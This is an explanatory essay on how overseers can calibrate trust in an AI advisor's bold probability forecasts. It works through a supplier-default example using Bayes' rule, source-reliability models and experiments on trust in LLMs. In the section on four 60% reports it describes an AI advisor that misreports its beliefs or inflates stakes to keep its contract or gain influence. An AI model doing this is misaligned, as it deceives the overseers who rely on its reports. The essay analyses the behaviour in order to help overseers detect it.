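# How overseers should update trust in an AI advisor that makes bold predictions

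## The overseer's problem and the ideas needed to state it

People have long taken advice they cannot judge for themselves from doctors, surveyors, credit analysts and weather services. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) traces the difficulty of judging such advisors back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender. AI systems now give such advice too, often as a probability. The overseer is the person or institution that receives the advice, acts on it and decides how much to rely on the advisor. When the advisor makes a surprising prediction, the overseer must decide how far to believe it and how to treat the advisor afterwards.

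Suppose a purchasing department buys parts from many small suppliers. In any 90-day period, about 5% of such suppliers default, meaning they can no longer meet their obligations. The department uses an AI advisor that reads company filings, payment data and news. The advisor reports a 60% probability that a particular supplier will default within 90 days. Nobody in the department can check all of the advisor's reasoning. Finding a second supplier for the part costs money, but so does having none if the first defaults.

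### From 5% to what?

A single forecast of 60% is hard to refute, because the advisor also allowed a 40% chance that the supplier would survive. Stated probabilities can be tested only over many forecasts, by checking their calibration. If the advisor is well calibrated, about 60% of the suppliers to which it gives a 60% chance of default will default. The 5% is the baseline, the probability the department would use if it had no advisor. A prediction is bold when it is far from the baseline, so boldness depends on the case as well as the number. A forecast of 60% would hardly be bold in a trade where half the firms fail every quarter.

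Bayes' rule gives the way to move from a baseline to a new probability, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 5% becomes 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the supplier is going to default, divided by its probability if the supplier is not. For a medical test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains, this is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. Here the evidence is the advisor's report. In an invented example, the advisor reports a 60% probability of default for 32% of the suppliers that later default and for 5% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 32/5, or 6.4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by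 this ratio gives new odds of 6.4 to 19, or a probability of default of about 25%. Counting suppliers gives the same answer. Among 2,000 suppliers, 100 will default, and 32 of those receive a 60% report. Of the 1,900 that will not default, 95 also receive one. So 32 of the 127 suppliers with a 60% report default.

So the report multiplies the odds of default more than sixfold, but default remains the less likely outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incremental evidence, which is how much a piece of data changes a probability, from total evidence, which also includes the starting probability. Confusing the two produces the base-rate fallacy. For the department's own probability of default to reach 60%, the likelihood ratio would have to be 28.5.

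The department could simply adopt the advisor's 60% if it knew that the advisor was calibrated on suppliers like this one and had taken account of everything the department knows. Otherwise, it has to treat the 60% as evidence and decide how much weight to give it. Decision analysts call this the expert problem, and Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, offered the first theory of it wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* asks whether it matters to the decision maker that the expert is well calibrated, and suggests that calibration has no useful definition independent of the decision maker. The supplier example shows why one might think so. If the advisor's warning rests on late deliveries that the department noticed a month ago, the department has already raised its own estimate above 5%, so the warning adds little, though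 it would be informative to someone who hadn't noticed them.

### Drawing the problem as a network

The likelihood ratio of 6.4 depends on how good the advisor is, which the department does not know. A Bayesian network represents problems like this, which involve several related uncertain quantities. Each quantity is a node. An arrow runs from one node to another if the state of the first directly affects the probabilities of the second, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its start. Each node has a table of conditional probabilities, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

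Three nodes are enough here: whether the supplier will default (probability 5%), whether the advisor is competent (say 50%), and whether the advisor reports 60%. Arrows run from the default and competence nodes to the report node, whose probability table might look like this.

| Chance that the advisor reports 60% | Supplier will default | Supplier will not default |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor is competent | 56% | 2% |
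| Advisor is not competent | 8% | 8% |

An incompetent advisor sounds the alarm equally often in both columns, so its alarms carry no information. Averaging the two rows gives the 32% and 5% used above. If the department were 90% sure that the advisor was competent, the likelihood ratio would be nearly 20 and the probability of default about 51%. If it were only 10% sure, the same report would raise the probability of default from the baseline of 5% to about 8%. Two colleagues who disagree about whether to act on the report may therefore disagree mostly about the advisor's competence.

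Inference in such a network also runs against the arrows. The report is evidence about the advisor as well as the supplier, because competent and incompetent advisors issue such reports at different rates. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) addresses this two-way inference, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares models that build on it.

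### Competence and honesty

The small network leaves out honesty, because it assumes that the advisor reports what it believes. Competence is how well the advisor's beliefs match the world, and honesty is how well its reports match its beliefs. Weather forecasters have distinguished the two for decades. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) uses "consistency" for the agreement between a forecaster's judgment and the forecast issued, "quality" for the agreement between the forecast and what happened, and "value" for the benefit to whoever uses the forecast. A consistent forecast can still be poor, and an inconsistent one can be right by luck.

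"Belief" is hard to define for an AI system. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when it is not under pressure to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A model is then inaccurate when its belief is false, and it lies when it states something other than its belief to get the receiver to accept that statement. The department could apply this test by asking the advisor about the supplier in several wordings, in a setting where the answer has no consequences. If the advisor says 20% there and 60% in its report to management, incompetence is not the most likely explanation. However, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that researchers sometimes have no insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true,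 and calls honesty "operationally undefined" in those cases.

An overseer therefore holds two beliefs about an advisor, one about its honesty and one about its ability, and a single observation can raise one while lowering the other. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this as a game in which a user decides whether to hand tasks to an agent without knowing either. An advisor that admits it cannot tell whether a supplier will default looks more honest but less able. The game also shows how a dishonest advisor can bluff without being punished, because an overseer convinced of its honesty will treat a failed prediction as an honest mistake.

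### Trust, influence weight and reliance

The question "How much do we trust it?" often combines three questions. Strictly speaking, trust is a belief, namely the overseer's probability that the advisor's reports track the truth, such as the 50% in the network above. If the overseer is unsure of that probability, trust can be a distribution over possible values.

An advisor's influence weight is its share in the combined forecast. Suppose the advisor puts the supplier's risk at 60%, a credit insurer puts it at 10%, and the department takes a weighted average, giving the advisor a weight of 0.2 and the insurer 0.8. The combined forecast is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%. An advisor that merits a good deal of trust may still deserve a small weight because it repeats what the other forecasters already know. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement adds nothing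 to the guru's own word.

Reliance is what the overseer lets the advisor's word decide, and up to what stakes. The department might let the advisor put a supplier on a watch list without asking anyone, let it place back-up orders up to some limit, and never let it cancel a contract. Researchers who study people using AI make a similar distinction. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavioural choice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that someone may not trust a system highly and still have to rely on it, as a department with no other source of credit data would. The review also discusses appropriate reliance, a stricter notion that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An overseer who accepts everything from an accurate advisor falls short of that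 standard and is merely complying. Unlike individuals, who rely by habit and case by case, an institution can write its reliance down beforehand as a permission, which makes it easier to inspect and withdraw.

### Four reports of 60%

The same report, 60% and urgent, could come from four quite different advisors.

One advisor has found unpaid wages and a broken loan agreement in the supplier's filings, and firms in that condition default about 60% of the time. This is justified boldness, which the department should not discourage. Another advisor has misread similar filings. It believes the risk is 60%, but firms with this supplier's profile default about 20% of the time, so the advisor is overconfident. A third advisor has read the filings well and believes the risk is 20%. It reports 60% because the department calls a meeting only for risks above 50%, and advisors whose warnings lead to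 meetings keep their contracts. This is strategic boldness, which means reporting a more extreme probability than one believes because the extreme report brings more reward or influence.

The last advisor gives the right probability of a default but exaggerates the consequences. It says a default would stop the production line for a quarter, when two other firms make the same part and the likely result is a fortnight's delay. This is importance inflation, which means overstating how much depends on a claim in order to gain attention, weight or action. The closest named practice is the one Greenberg (2022) describes in *Importance Hacking*, in which scientists write up a result of little value so that reviewers take it for an important one. Greenberg stresses that such results replicate. The inflated warning about the supplier can likewise come true, and the advisor's forecasting record will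 look spotless.

| | Evidence supports | Advisor believes | Advisor reports | Stated cost of default | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified boldness | 60% | 60% | 60% | two weeks' delay | two weeks' delay |
| Overconfidence | 20% | 60% | 60% | two weeks' delay | two weeks' delay |
| Strategic boldness | 20% | 20% | 60% | two weeks' delay | two weeks' delay |
| Importance inflation | 60% | 60% | 60% | a quarter's lost production | two weeks' delay |

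One outcome does little to tell these advisors apart. The supplier's survival has a probability of 40% if the boldness is justified and 80% if the advisor is overconfident, so it favours overconfidence by a likelihood ratio of only 2. A long run of outcomes will show whether events the advisor predicts at 60% happen 60% or 20% of the time. It will not separate the overconfident advisor from the strategic one, because both report 60% when the evidence supports 20%, so their records look identical. The overseer still needs to distinguish them, because reading 60% as 20% corrects a stable overconfidence, whereas a strategic advisor may respond to the discount by reporting 90%.

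The categories can overlap. Goldman notes that interests can distort even a sincere expert's opinions, so an advisor influenced by a reward may be overconfident without lying. A single report can also exaggerate both the probability and the stakes.

### Why a rule against boldness fails

Since three of these four advisors mislead the department, a cautious overseer might mark down any advisor that strays far from the baseline. Under that rule, an advisor does best by reporting 5% for every supplier. Its reports would be calibrated, because about 5% of suppliers do default, but they would be useless. It would give the same report for sound firms and failing ones, so its likelihood ratio would always be 1 and the department would never change its estimate.

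Forecast verification, the branch of meteorology that checks forecasts against the weather, has the terms the overseer needs. The guide published by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, and sharpness as the tendency to predict extreme values. A forecast that always repeats the long-term average has no sharpness. As an example of a forecast with high quality but little value, the guide gives clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. If the department penalised all bold predictions, it would receive mostly forecasts of this kind, and the advisor that had found the unpaid wages would be penalised most.

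The same guide makes a more respectable argument for exaggeration, which is that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when missing it would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. An overseer who knows the costs can get the same protection without exaggerating the probability. If a back-up order costs $20,000 and would save $200,000 in a default, placing it saves money on average whenever the probability of default exceeds 10%. The department's own figure of 25% already justifies the order, so there is no need to raise it to 60%.

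### The order of the decisions

Many overseers have no procedure for this. How people adjust their trust in an AI advisor without one is the natural place to begin, because any rule has to improve on it. With a procedure, overseers make decisions at each stage of a prediction. When the report arrives, the department must decide what to believe about the supplier and whether the report's boldness should itself change its trust. At that point it can only compare the report with what it already thinks, which is expectation-based updating. Goldman discusses a version of this under Philip Kitcher's name for it, "direct calibration", and observes that a true novice cannot use it because they have no opinions on the subject worth consulting. The department is slightly better off because it has its 5% estimate.

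Ninety days later, anyone can see whether the supplier defaulted. Goldman emphasizes that people who can't assess a prediction when it is made may be able to check it later. In Goldman's example, only an expert can assess today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date will be able to see whether it happens. This is why Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. To update on outcomes, the department has to decide what to record, which scoring rule to apply, and how to turn scores into a reputation it can compare with those of other forecasters, human or AI.

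The department must next work out how an advisor that gains from being relied on would distort its reports, how to revise influence weights so that distortion doesn't benefit the advisor, and how to check the advisor's claims of importance when its probability record can't be used to test them. It must also decide how to treat predictions when its own actions may change the outcome. If it drops the supplier because of the report, the lost orders may cause the default, while lending the supplier money may prevent it. The department can set the terms of reliance, including what would make it withdraw a permission, only after it has settled these questions.

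## How people update trust in AI advisors without a procedure

Overseers without a procedure still update their trust in an advisor, case by case and based on impressions. People do this fairly well when they soon learn whether each piece of advice was right. When they never find out, an advisor that has always been wrong can be as persuasive as one that has always been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in four experiments.

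### Four experiments with good and bad advisors

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an advisor. The advisor, usually a large language model (LLM), argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. Over the first four conversations it was right 100%, 50% or 0% of the time. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation and others never did. Jones and colleagues preregistered the experiments, fixing their hypotheses and planned tests before analysing any data.

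The table gives the share of participants who switched in the fifth conversation, by the advisor's record in the first four.

| Experiment and advisor | Participants | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, LLM | 123 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, LLM | 128 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, LLM | 106 | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, LLM | 97 | no | 38% | – | 48% |
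| 4, LLM | 140 | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | 123 | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment gives the fairest test of feedback, because feedback was assigned at random. It also gave the advisor the hardest answer to change, since it ended on the correct answer each participant held most confidently, while the first two ended on a question the participant had felt unsure about. Everyone who switched in the third experiment therefore gave up a right answer for a wrong one. With feedback, 67% followed the advisor that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

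Deferring to the advisor was reasonable, even if the 67% looks like gullibility, because these people had just learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong and that the advisor had been right all four times. Four correct answers from an advisor can be enough to make an overseer accept a wrong one.

People without feedback noticed some of the errors. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own and only 48% of the false ones. Yet by the fifth conversation they were no more wary of the advisor whose false answers they had resisted. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude, without confirmation, that the advisor is unreliable. They also describe an earlier experiment with human advisors, in which Yaniv and Kleinberger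 (2000) asked people to date historical events. Those participants could judge an advisor's quality without feedback, perhaps because some guesses were absurd or came with very wide ranges. The purchasing department has no such clue when it gets a 60% forecast of default, which is never absurd on its face.

Even with feedback, participants in the first experiment often followed bad advice. They rated the advisor that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still took its advice on the last question. They also rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations for its wrong answers (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had instructed it to mislead. An overseer who relies on impressions will also have trouble telling an overconfident advisor from a strategic one.

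### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the advisor from the start, although the researchers had expected them to begin wary and defer once it had proved itself. In the fourth experiment, the LLM won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record, and 90% in the fifth, after four correct answers, but the rise was not statistically significant. For the LLM that was right half the time, the figure fell to 55%. A perfect record may still increase reliance, because the figure rose from 74% to 90% in a later comparison that adjusted for how often the advisor was arguing for the truth.

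Across all five conversations, LLMs persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. Several features of the experiments limit what that gap shows. Participants weren't told which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those talking to an LLM guessed correctly. The human advisors were other participants, with no special knowledge of the questions. The LLM's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. In one condition of the third experiment, "the LLM Assistant" stated an answer without arguing for it. Those hints changed 17% of minds, compared with 42% for full conversations, which suggests that the arguments had more effect than the AI label. A credit analyst with 20 years' experience might do better against the LLM than a student did.

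High initial reliance can do harm when users overestimate an AI system's accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measures two ways in which users misjudge these models. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. According to UC Irvine (2025), where the research took place, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy, but explanations that conveyed the model's uncertainty could help them judge it better. So an advisor may have useful information about its own reliability that its prose doesn't convey. Asking it for a probability at least gives the department a figure to check.

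### Learning to discount a stated confidence

People can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence if they see outcomes quickly. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people watch a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then named the more common colour and stated its confidence, and the participant judged whether it was right. The colours were equally common, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. Each participant did this 50 times and saw the result immediately each time. The AI was right half the time in every group, but it was overconfident in one, underconfident in another and reasonably well calibrated in a third. In a fourth group, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

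People can adjust for an overconfident or underconfident AI more easily than for one whose confidence scale is reversed. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. With the backwards AI, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of that group never really learned the pattern.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a short formula:

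log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so 50% becomes zero and higher probabilities become positive. The number *b* is baseline trust, which moves the whole scale up or down, and *w* is how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both in proportion to the gap between what the participant expected and what happened. With the overconfident AI, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while *w* rose from around 0.5 to nearly 3. By the formula, people with those average values would first read a stated 60% as about a 70% chance of being right, and by the end as about 32%. This change was in the right direction, because most of this AI's answers below 75% confidence were wrong.

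This is encouraging for an overseer whose advisor has a stable bias. But participants received 50 unambiguous results in about nine minutes, while the purchasing department waits 90 days for each one.

### Confidence as a substitute for a record

People who don't know an advisor's track record often go by how sure the advisor sounds. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, call this the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, students compared two fictional financial advisors who gave the probability that various stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor to the reasonably well calibrated one. Wake Forest University (2001) reported that two thirds of participants in similar experiments had this preference.

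The students could see how the stocks had done, yet the record did not expose the exaggeration. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, offer several explanations, including one that matters a great deal for overseers. Both advisors always favoured the same direction, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points, for example saying 80% instead of 65%. The favoured direction proved right for 18 of the 24 stocks, so anyone comparing the advisors stock by stock would see the overconfident one come closer to the truth 18 times. Exaggerating hurt that advisor's accuracy only on the other six, where the harm is easy to miss without a tally. Casual case-by-case judgment can therefore reward strategic boldness even when every outcome is visible.

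Sah and colleagues then varied confidence and accuracy separately. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, received an advisor's estimate and could revise their own, with prizes for accuracy. The advisor's stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and its estimates were either all right or all wrong. In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight each time. They gave inaccurate advisors a lower average credibility rating when the advisors were confident (2.23) than when they were hesitant (2.84), but rated accurate advisors slightly higher when they were confident (4.00 against 3.67).

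The second study, with 377 people, withheld feedback from some participants and charged others a lottery ticket for it. Without feedback, the advisor's accuracy did not affect its influence. People moved 93% of the way from their own estimate to a confident advisor's, and 60% of the way to a hesitant one's. When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of those with a hesitant advisor bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident advisor. Confidence therefore discouraged people from getting the feedback that could have shown it was unjustified. A department that audits only the forecasts that sound doubtful will likewise leave unjustified confidence unchecked.

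*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found, in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, that an honest advisor does not have to fake certainty to be listened to. People thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of advisors who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who called one event more likely than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick uncertain advice than certain advice. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was a confident-seeming advisor who added "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found in most of their later studies that people followed a forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value.

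These results limit the confidence heuristic but don't overturn it. People seem to like advisors who sound assured, and an advisor can sound assured while saying "20%". But both of Price and Stone's advisors gave numerical probabilities, and students still preferred the more extreme one. An advisor competing for the department's attention may therefore gain nothing by claiming certainty but still gain by reporting 60% instead of 20%. However, *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers judge moderately confident forecasters to be more expert than highly confident ones.

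### Who gets the blame

In many organisations an employee passes on what the AI advisor found, so people have to divide their trust between the two. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied how 157 online participants did this. Each played a student planning a course schedule with a human advisor. In some versions the advisor overlooked an invalid course. The advisor then found the mistake by checking a rule book, or an AI assistant caught it, either when the advisor consulted the assistant or through automatic monitoring. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

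The mistake still lowered trust in the human advisor. Average trust without an error and with one was 85 and 64 out of 100 when there was no AI, and 83 and 67 when the advisor consulted the AI. Trust in the AI did not rise when it caught the error. Kim and colleagues point out that participants had little basis for judging the AI, which never failed and gave neither reasons nor a confidence level. The study was also too small to rule out modest effects. Still, a department that relies on impressions could easily blame its analyst for the AI's bad forecast, or fail to credit the AI for catching the analyst's mistake.

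### How far the laboratory results carry

Most participants in the experiments on confidence were students, as were those in the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues. The fourth used American adults recruited online but gave all of them feedback, so the finding that people fail to learn about an AI advisor without feedback comes only from students at one university. The tasks were quiz questions, photographs and dots, and each study was short. Jones and colleagues did not pay for correct answers, and buyers with contracts at stake might think harder. None of these studies tested an institution that keeps files and can ask for a second opinion.

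The exact percentages probably won't transfer to a purchasing department. The finding that feedback matters is better supported, because Sah and colleagues found it with human advisors and weight estimates more than a decade before Jones and colleagues found it with chatbots.

### When trust should fall faster than it rises

Reliance on the LLMs fell readily after errors and rose little after successes. This is partly because reliance started at 83% and had little room to rise. If the initial trust was unearned, the fall is a correction. But people may also react more strongly to an error than to a success, and whether they should depends on how informative each outcome is about the advisor.

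Suppose the department asks the advisor whether certain filings mention a broken loan agreement, and someone can check the answer by reading the filings. A good advisor answers such questions correctly 95% of the time and a poor one 50%. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the advisor is good by 1.9 (95/50), while an error divides them by 10 (50/5). It takes four correct answers to outweigh one error, so trust should fall much faster than it rises.

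The asymmetry is reversed for the 60% default forecasts, so the department should gain more trust from a default than it loses from a survival. A default favours justified boldness over overconfidence by a factor of 3 (60/20), while a survival favours overconfidence by a factor of only 2 (80/40). A manager who treats every survival as a false alarm will be too hard on a good advisor, because 40% of the suppliers it gives a 60% chance of default will survive.

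With enough practice, people can update their trust correctly, adjusting it more after the more informative outcome. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, people with the overconfident AI adjusted their baseline trust faster after its errors than after its successes (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). People with the underconfident AI adjusted theirs faster after its successes than after its errors (0.51 and 0.14).

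Another risk of losing trust quickly is that the department may stop collecting evidence about the advisor. If it stops consulting the advisor after one bad forecast, it will never learn that it was too harsh, whereas if it trusts the advisor too much, it will keep seeing outcomes that can correct the mistake. The department can avoid this risk by continuing to log the advisor's forecasts after it stops acting on them.

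## Judging a bold claim before the outcome is known

For 90 days after a warning, the department has no outcome to learn from, so it must rely on expectation-based updating. In its three-node network, competent advisors report a 60% chance of default for 4.7% of suppliers, and incompetent advisors do so for 8%. A 60% report therefore lowers the probability that the advisor is competent from 50% to 37%, even as it raises the probability of default from 5% to 25%.

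### A source that either knows or guesses

Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, consider what to believe when witnesses report something unlikely. Their model, as Merdes and colleagues present it, has the same three nodes but needs fewer numbers. It handles yes-or-no claims, so suppose the advisor says only that the supplier will default. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one says yes with a fixed probability, *a*, whether or not the claim is true.

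| Chance that the advisor says "default" | Supplier will default | Supplier will not default |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor is reliable | 1 | 0 |
| Advisor is unreliable | *a* | *a* |

Let *h* be the baseline and *r* the department's trust, here the probability that the advisor is reliable. The model treats the supplier's fate and the advisor's reliability as independent until the report arrives. If the supplier is going to default, the advisor gives the warning either because it is reliable or because it is unreliable and happens to say yes. Together these have probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If the supplier is not going to default, only an unreliable advisor gives the warning, with probability (1 − *r*)*a*. Weighting the two cases by *h* and 1 − *h* and adding them gives the overall probability of a warning, which simplifies to *hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*. Bayes' rule then gives both updates:

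new belief = *h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

new trust = *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

With a baseline of 5%, trust of 80% and *a* at 50%, a warning raises belief in the default to 32% and lowers trust to 29%. Suppose reliable advisors assess 800 suppliers and unreliable ones assess 200. The reliable advisors give 40 warnings, all correct. The unreliable ones give 100, of which 5 are correct by luck. Of the 140 warnings, 45 (32%) are correct and 40 (29%) come from reliable advisors. If *a* is only 10%, the unreliable advisors give 20 warnings, one of them correct. Then 41 of the 60 warnings are correct, so belief rises to 68%, and 40 come from reliable advisors, so trust falls only to 67%.

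### How readily a bad advisor would say the same thing

The two results differ only in *a*, the chance that an unreliable advisor would give this warning. A reliable advisor gives it with probability *h* = 5%, because 5% of suppliers default. The warning therefore multiplies the odds that the advisor is reliable by *h*/*a*, so trust falls only if *a* is above 5%.

| Chance *a* that an unreliable advisor gives the warning | Belief in default afterwards | Trust afterwards (from 80%) |
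|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 29% |
| 10% | 68% | 67% |
| 5% | 81% | 80% |
| 1% | 95% | 95% |

The last row would suit an overseer whose main worry is an advisor whose predictions stay too close to the baseline. Such an advisor rarely warns of anything, so a warning is evidence that the overseer's advisor is not of this kind, and a reason to trust it more.

A low baseline alone does not make a claim suspicious. In McGrew's example of a fair lottery, a witness who names the winning number loses no credibility, although that number was very unlikely to win, because a witness who made up a number would have been just as unlikely to pick it. The same holds if the department asks which of 20 similar suppliers will default next. Each has a 5% chance, and a guessing advisor names each of them 5% of the time, so trust stays at 80% whichever one the advisor names.

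Merdes and colleagues follow Bovens and Hartmann in setting *a* at 50% by default, which fits credit warnings poorly because few departments would keep an advisor that warned about half their suppliers. The department can get a better figure from its log, without waiting for any outcome. If the advisor is unreliable, the share of suppliers it has warned about is an estimate of *a*. The department's belief in the next warning would be 73% if the advisor has warned about 8% of suppliers, and 32% if it has warned about half of them.

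A message's rarity can be a reason to trust it less, even when its likelihood ratio stays the same. Suppose the advisor's published error rates show that it gives its top warning to 56% of suppliers that default and 2% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 28, and would be the same if both rates were ten times lower. An overseer who fully trusts the published rates can ignore this difference in rarity. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, prove that an otherwise Bayesian person who takes rarity into account behaves as if the message might come from some other process. Their example is an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, which is so improbable that it suggests a scam. Suppose the overseer sees a 10% chance that the published rates are irrelevant because a software fault is flagging 5% of suppliers, whether or not they will default. The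 likelihood ratio is then about 22 for a warning with the original rates, but only about 8 for one with rates ten times lower.

### An advisor that is systematically wrong

An advisor can also do worse than guess, for instance by reading every debt as an asset. A model that the philosopher Erik Olsson developed with Staffan Angere allows for this. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, set it out and defend its assumptions. Trust becomes a distribution over *x*, the chance that the source's yes-or-no report is right. It runs from 0 (always wrong) through 0.5 (guesswork) to 1 (always right). If *M* is the mean of that distribution, the updates are:

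new odds of the claim = old odds × *M*/(1 − *M*)

new density at *x* = old density × [*xh* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *h*)] / [*Mh* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *h*)]

If the prior chance of default is 5%, a source of accuracy *x* will say "default" with probability 0.95 − 0.9*x*, which includes both correct warnings about failing suppliers and false warnings about sound ones. A common starting point for beliefs about *x* is the beta(2,1) distribution, whose density, 2*x*, favours higher accuracy and has a mean of 0.67. The advisor's warning then doubles the odds of default from 1:19 to 2:19, raising its probability from 5% to 9.5%. The warning also changes the density for *x* to 2*x*(0.95 − 0.9*x*)/0.35, which lowers the mean accuracy to 0.52.

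Belief rises much less than in the earlier example, mainly because trust starts lower. An advisor with *r* at 80% and *a* at 50% gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 67% for the advisor here. If Bovens and Hartmann's model starts from the same 67% expected accuracy, it also gives a belief of 9.5% and an updated expected accuracy of 52%.

Olsson's model goes wrong when an advisor gives several warnings before any outcome is known. After a second warning, about a different supplier, mean trust falls to 0.42. That is worse than guesswork, so the department would treat a third warning as evidence of the opposite and lower its estimate for the third supplier from 5% to 3.7%. It would do this without having seen the advisor make a mistake.

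Vallinder and Olsson's Source Symmetry assumption explains much of this. Under it, the source is equally reliable whether the claim is true or false, so an uninformed advisor must say "default" half the time. Vallinder and Olsson show that trust then rises after any message the overseer thought more than 50% likely and falls after any it thought less than 50% likely. They adopt the assumption for simplicity and note that the model works without it. The department should drop the assumption for a credit advisor that catches only half of all defaults but clears 98% of sound suppliers, as an advisor might well do.

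### What simulations found

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to test whether updating trust in this way makes beliefs more accurate. They tested Olsson's model, and Merdes and colleagues later added Bovens and Hartmann's. In each run, a source made ten reports about one claim, and each report was right with a fixed probability that the simulated overseer did not know. The researchers combined 21 values of that probability, from 0 to 1, with 21 base rates for the claim, and ran each combination 1,000 times. They scored the overseer's final belief by its squared distance from the truth, and compared this overseer with one that treated the source as 66% reliable throughout.

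Updating trust made almost no difference to accuracy when the overseers began with no idea whether the claim was true. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) point out in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* that, with good sources, the overseer using Olsson's model did slightly worse than the one that never changed its trust.

None of the overseers could detect a consistent liar if they trusted it at the start. Olsson's model can represent such a liar, but its updates never lead to that conclusion. Suppose an overseer starts with 50% belief in a falsehood and 0.67 trust in a source that keeps repeating it. The first report raises belief to 67%. The second report agrees with what the overseer believes, so trust rises to 0.70. After the third, the overseer is 90% sure of the falsehood and trusts the liar at 0.75. Starting from neutral trust doesn't solve the problem,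 because a source with a mean trust of 0.5 cannot change the overseer's belief.

Knowing the true base rate helped the overseers somewhat. Olsson's model then estimated the source's reliability well for claims that were nearly always true or nearly always false, and it coped better with liars. But at those extreme base rates, both models relied so heavily on expectation that they virtually ignored the reports. With a very reliable source, knowing the base rate made Olsson's model less accurate. The department is close to this situation, because its baseline is 5% and it pays the advisor to find the exceptions. In *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, Merdes (2018) concludes that the strategy fails systematically under uncharitable conditions but can beat a fixed guess when background knowledge is accurate enough.

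These simulated sources gave only yes-or-no answers, so the simulations don't cover an advisor that gives the department something it can check, such as by pointing to unpaid wages in a filing.

### Why the order of reports can matter

The simulated overseers updated locally, meaning that after each report they stored a new belief and a new level of trust, then treated the two as independent when the next report came. But a warning links the two, because the advisor is more likely to be reliable if the supplier does default. Local updating loses this link, so the result depends on the order of the reports.

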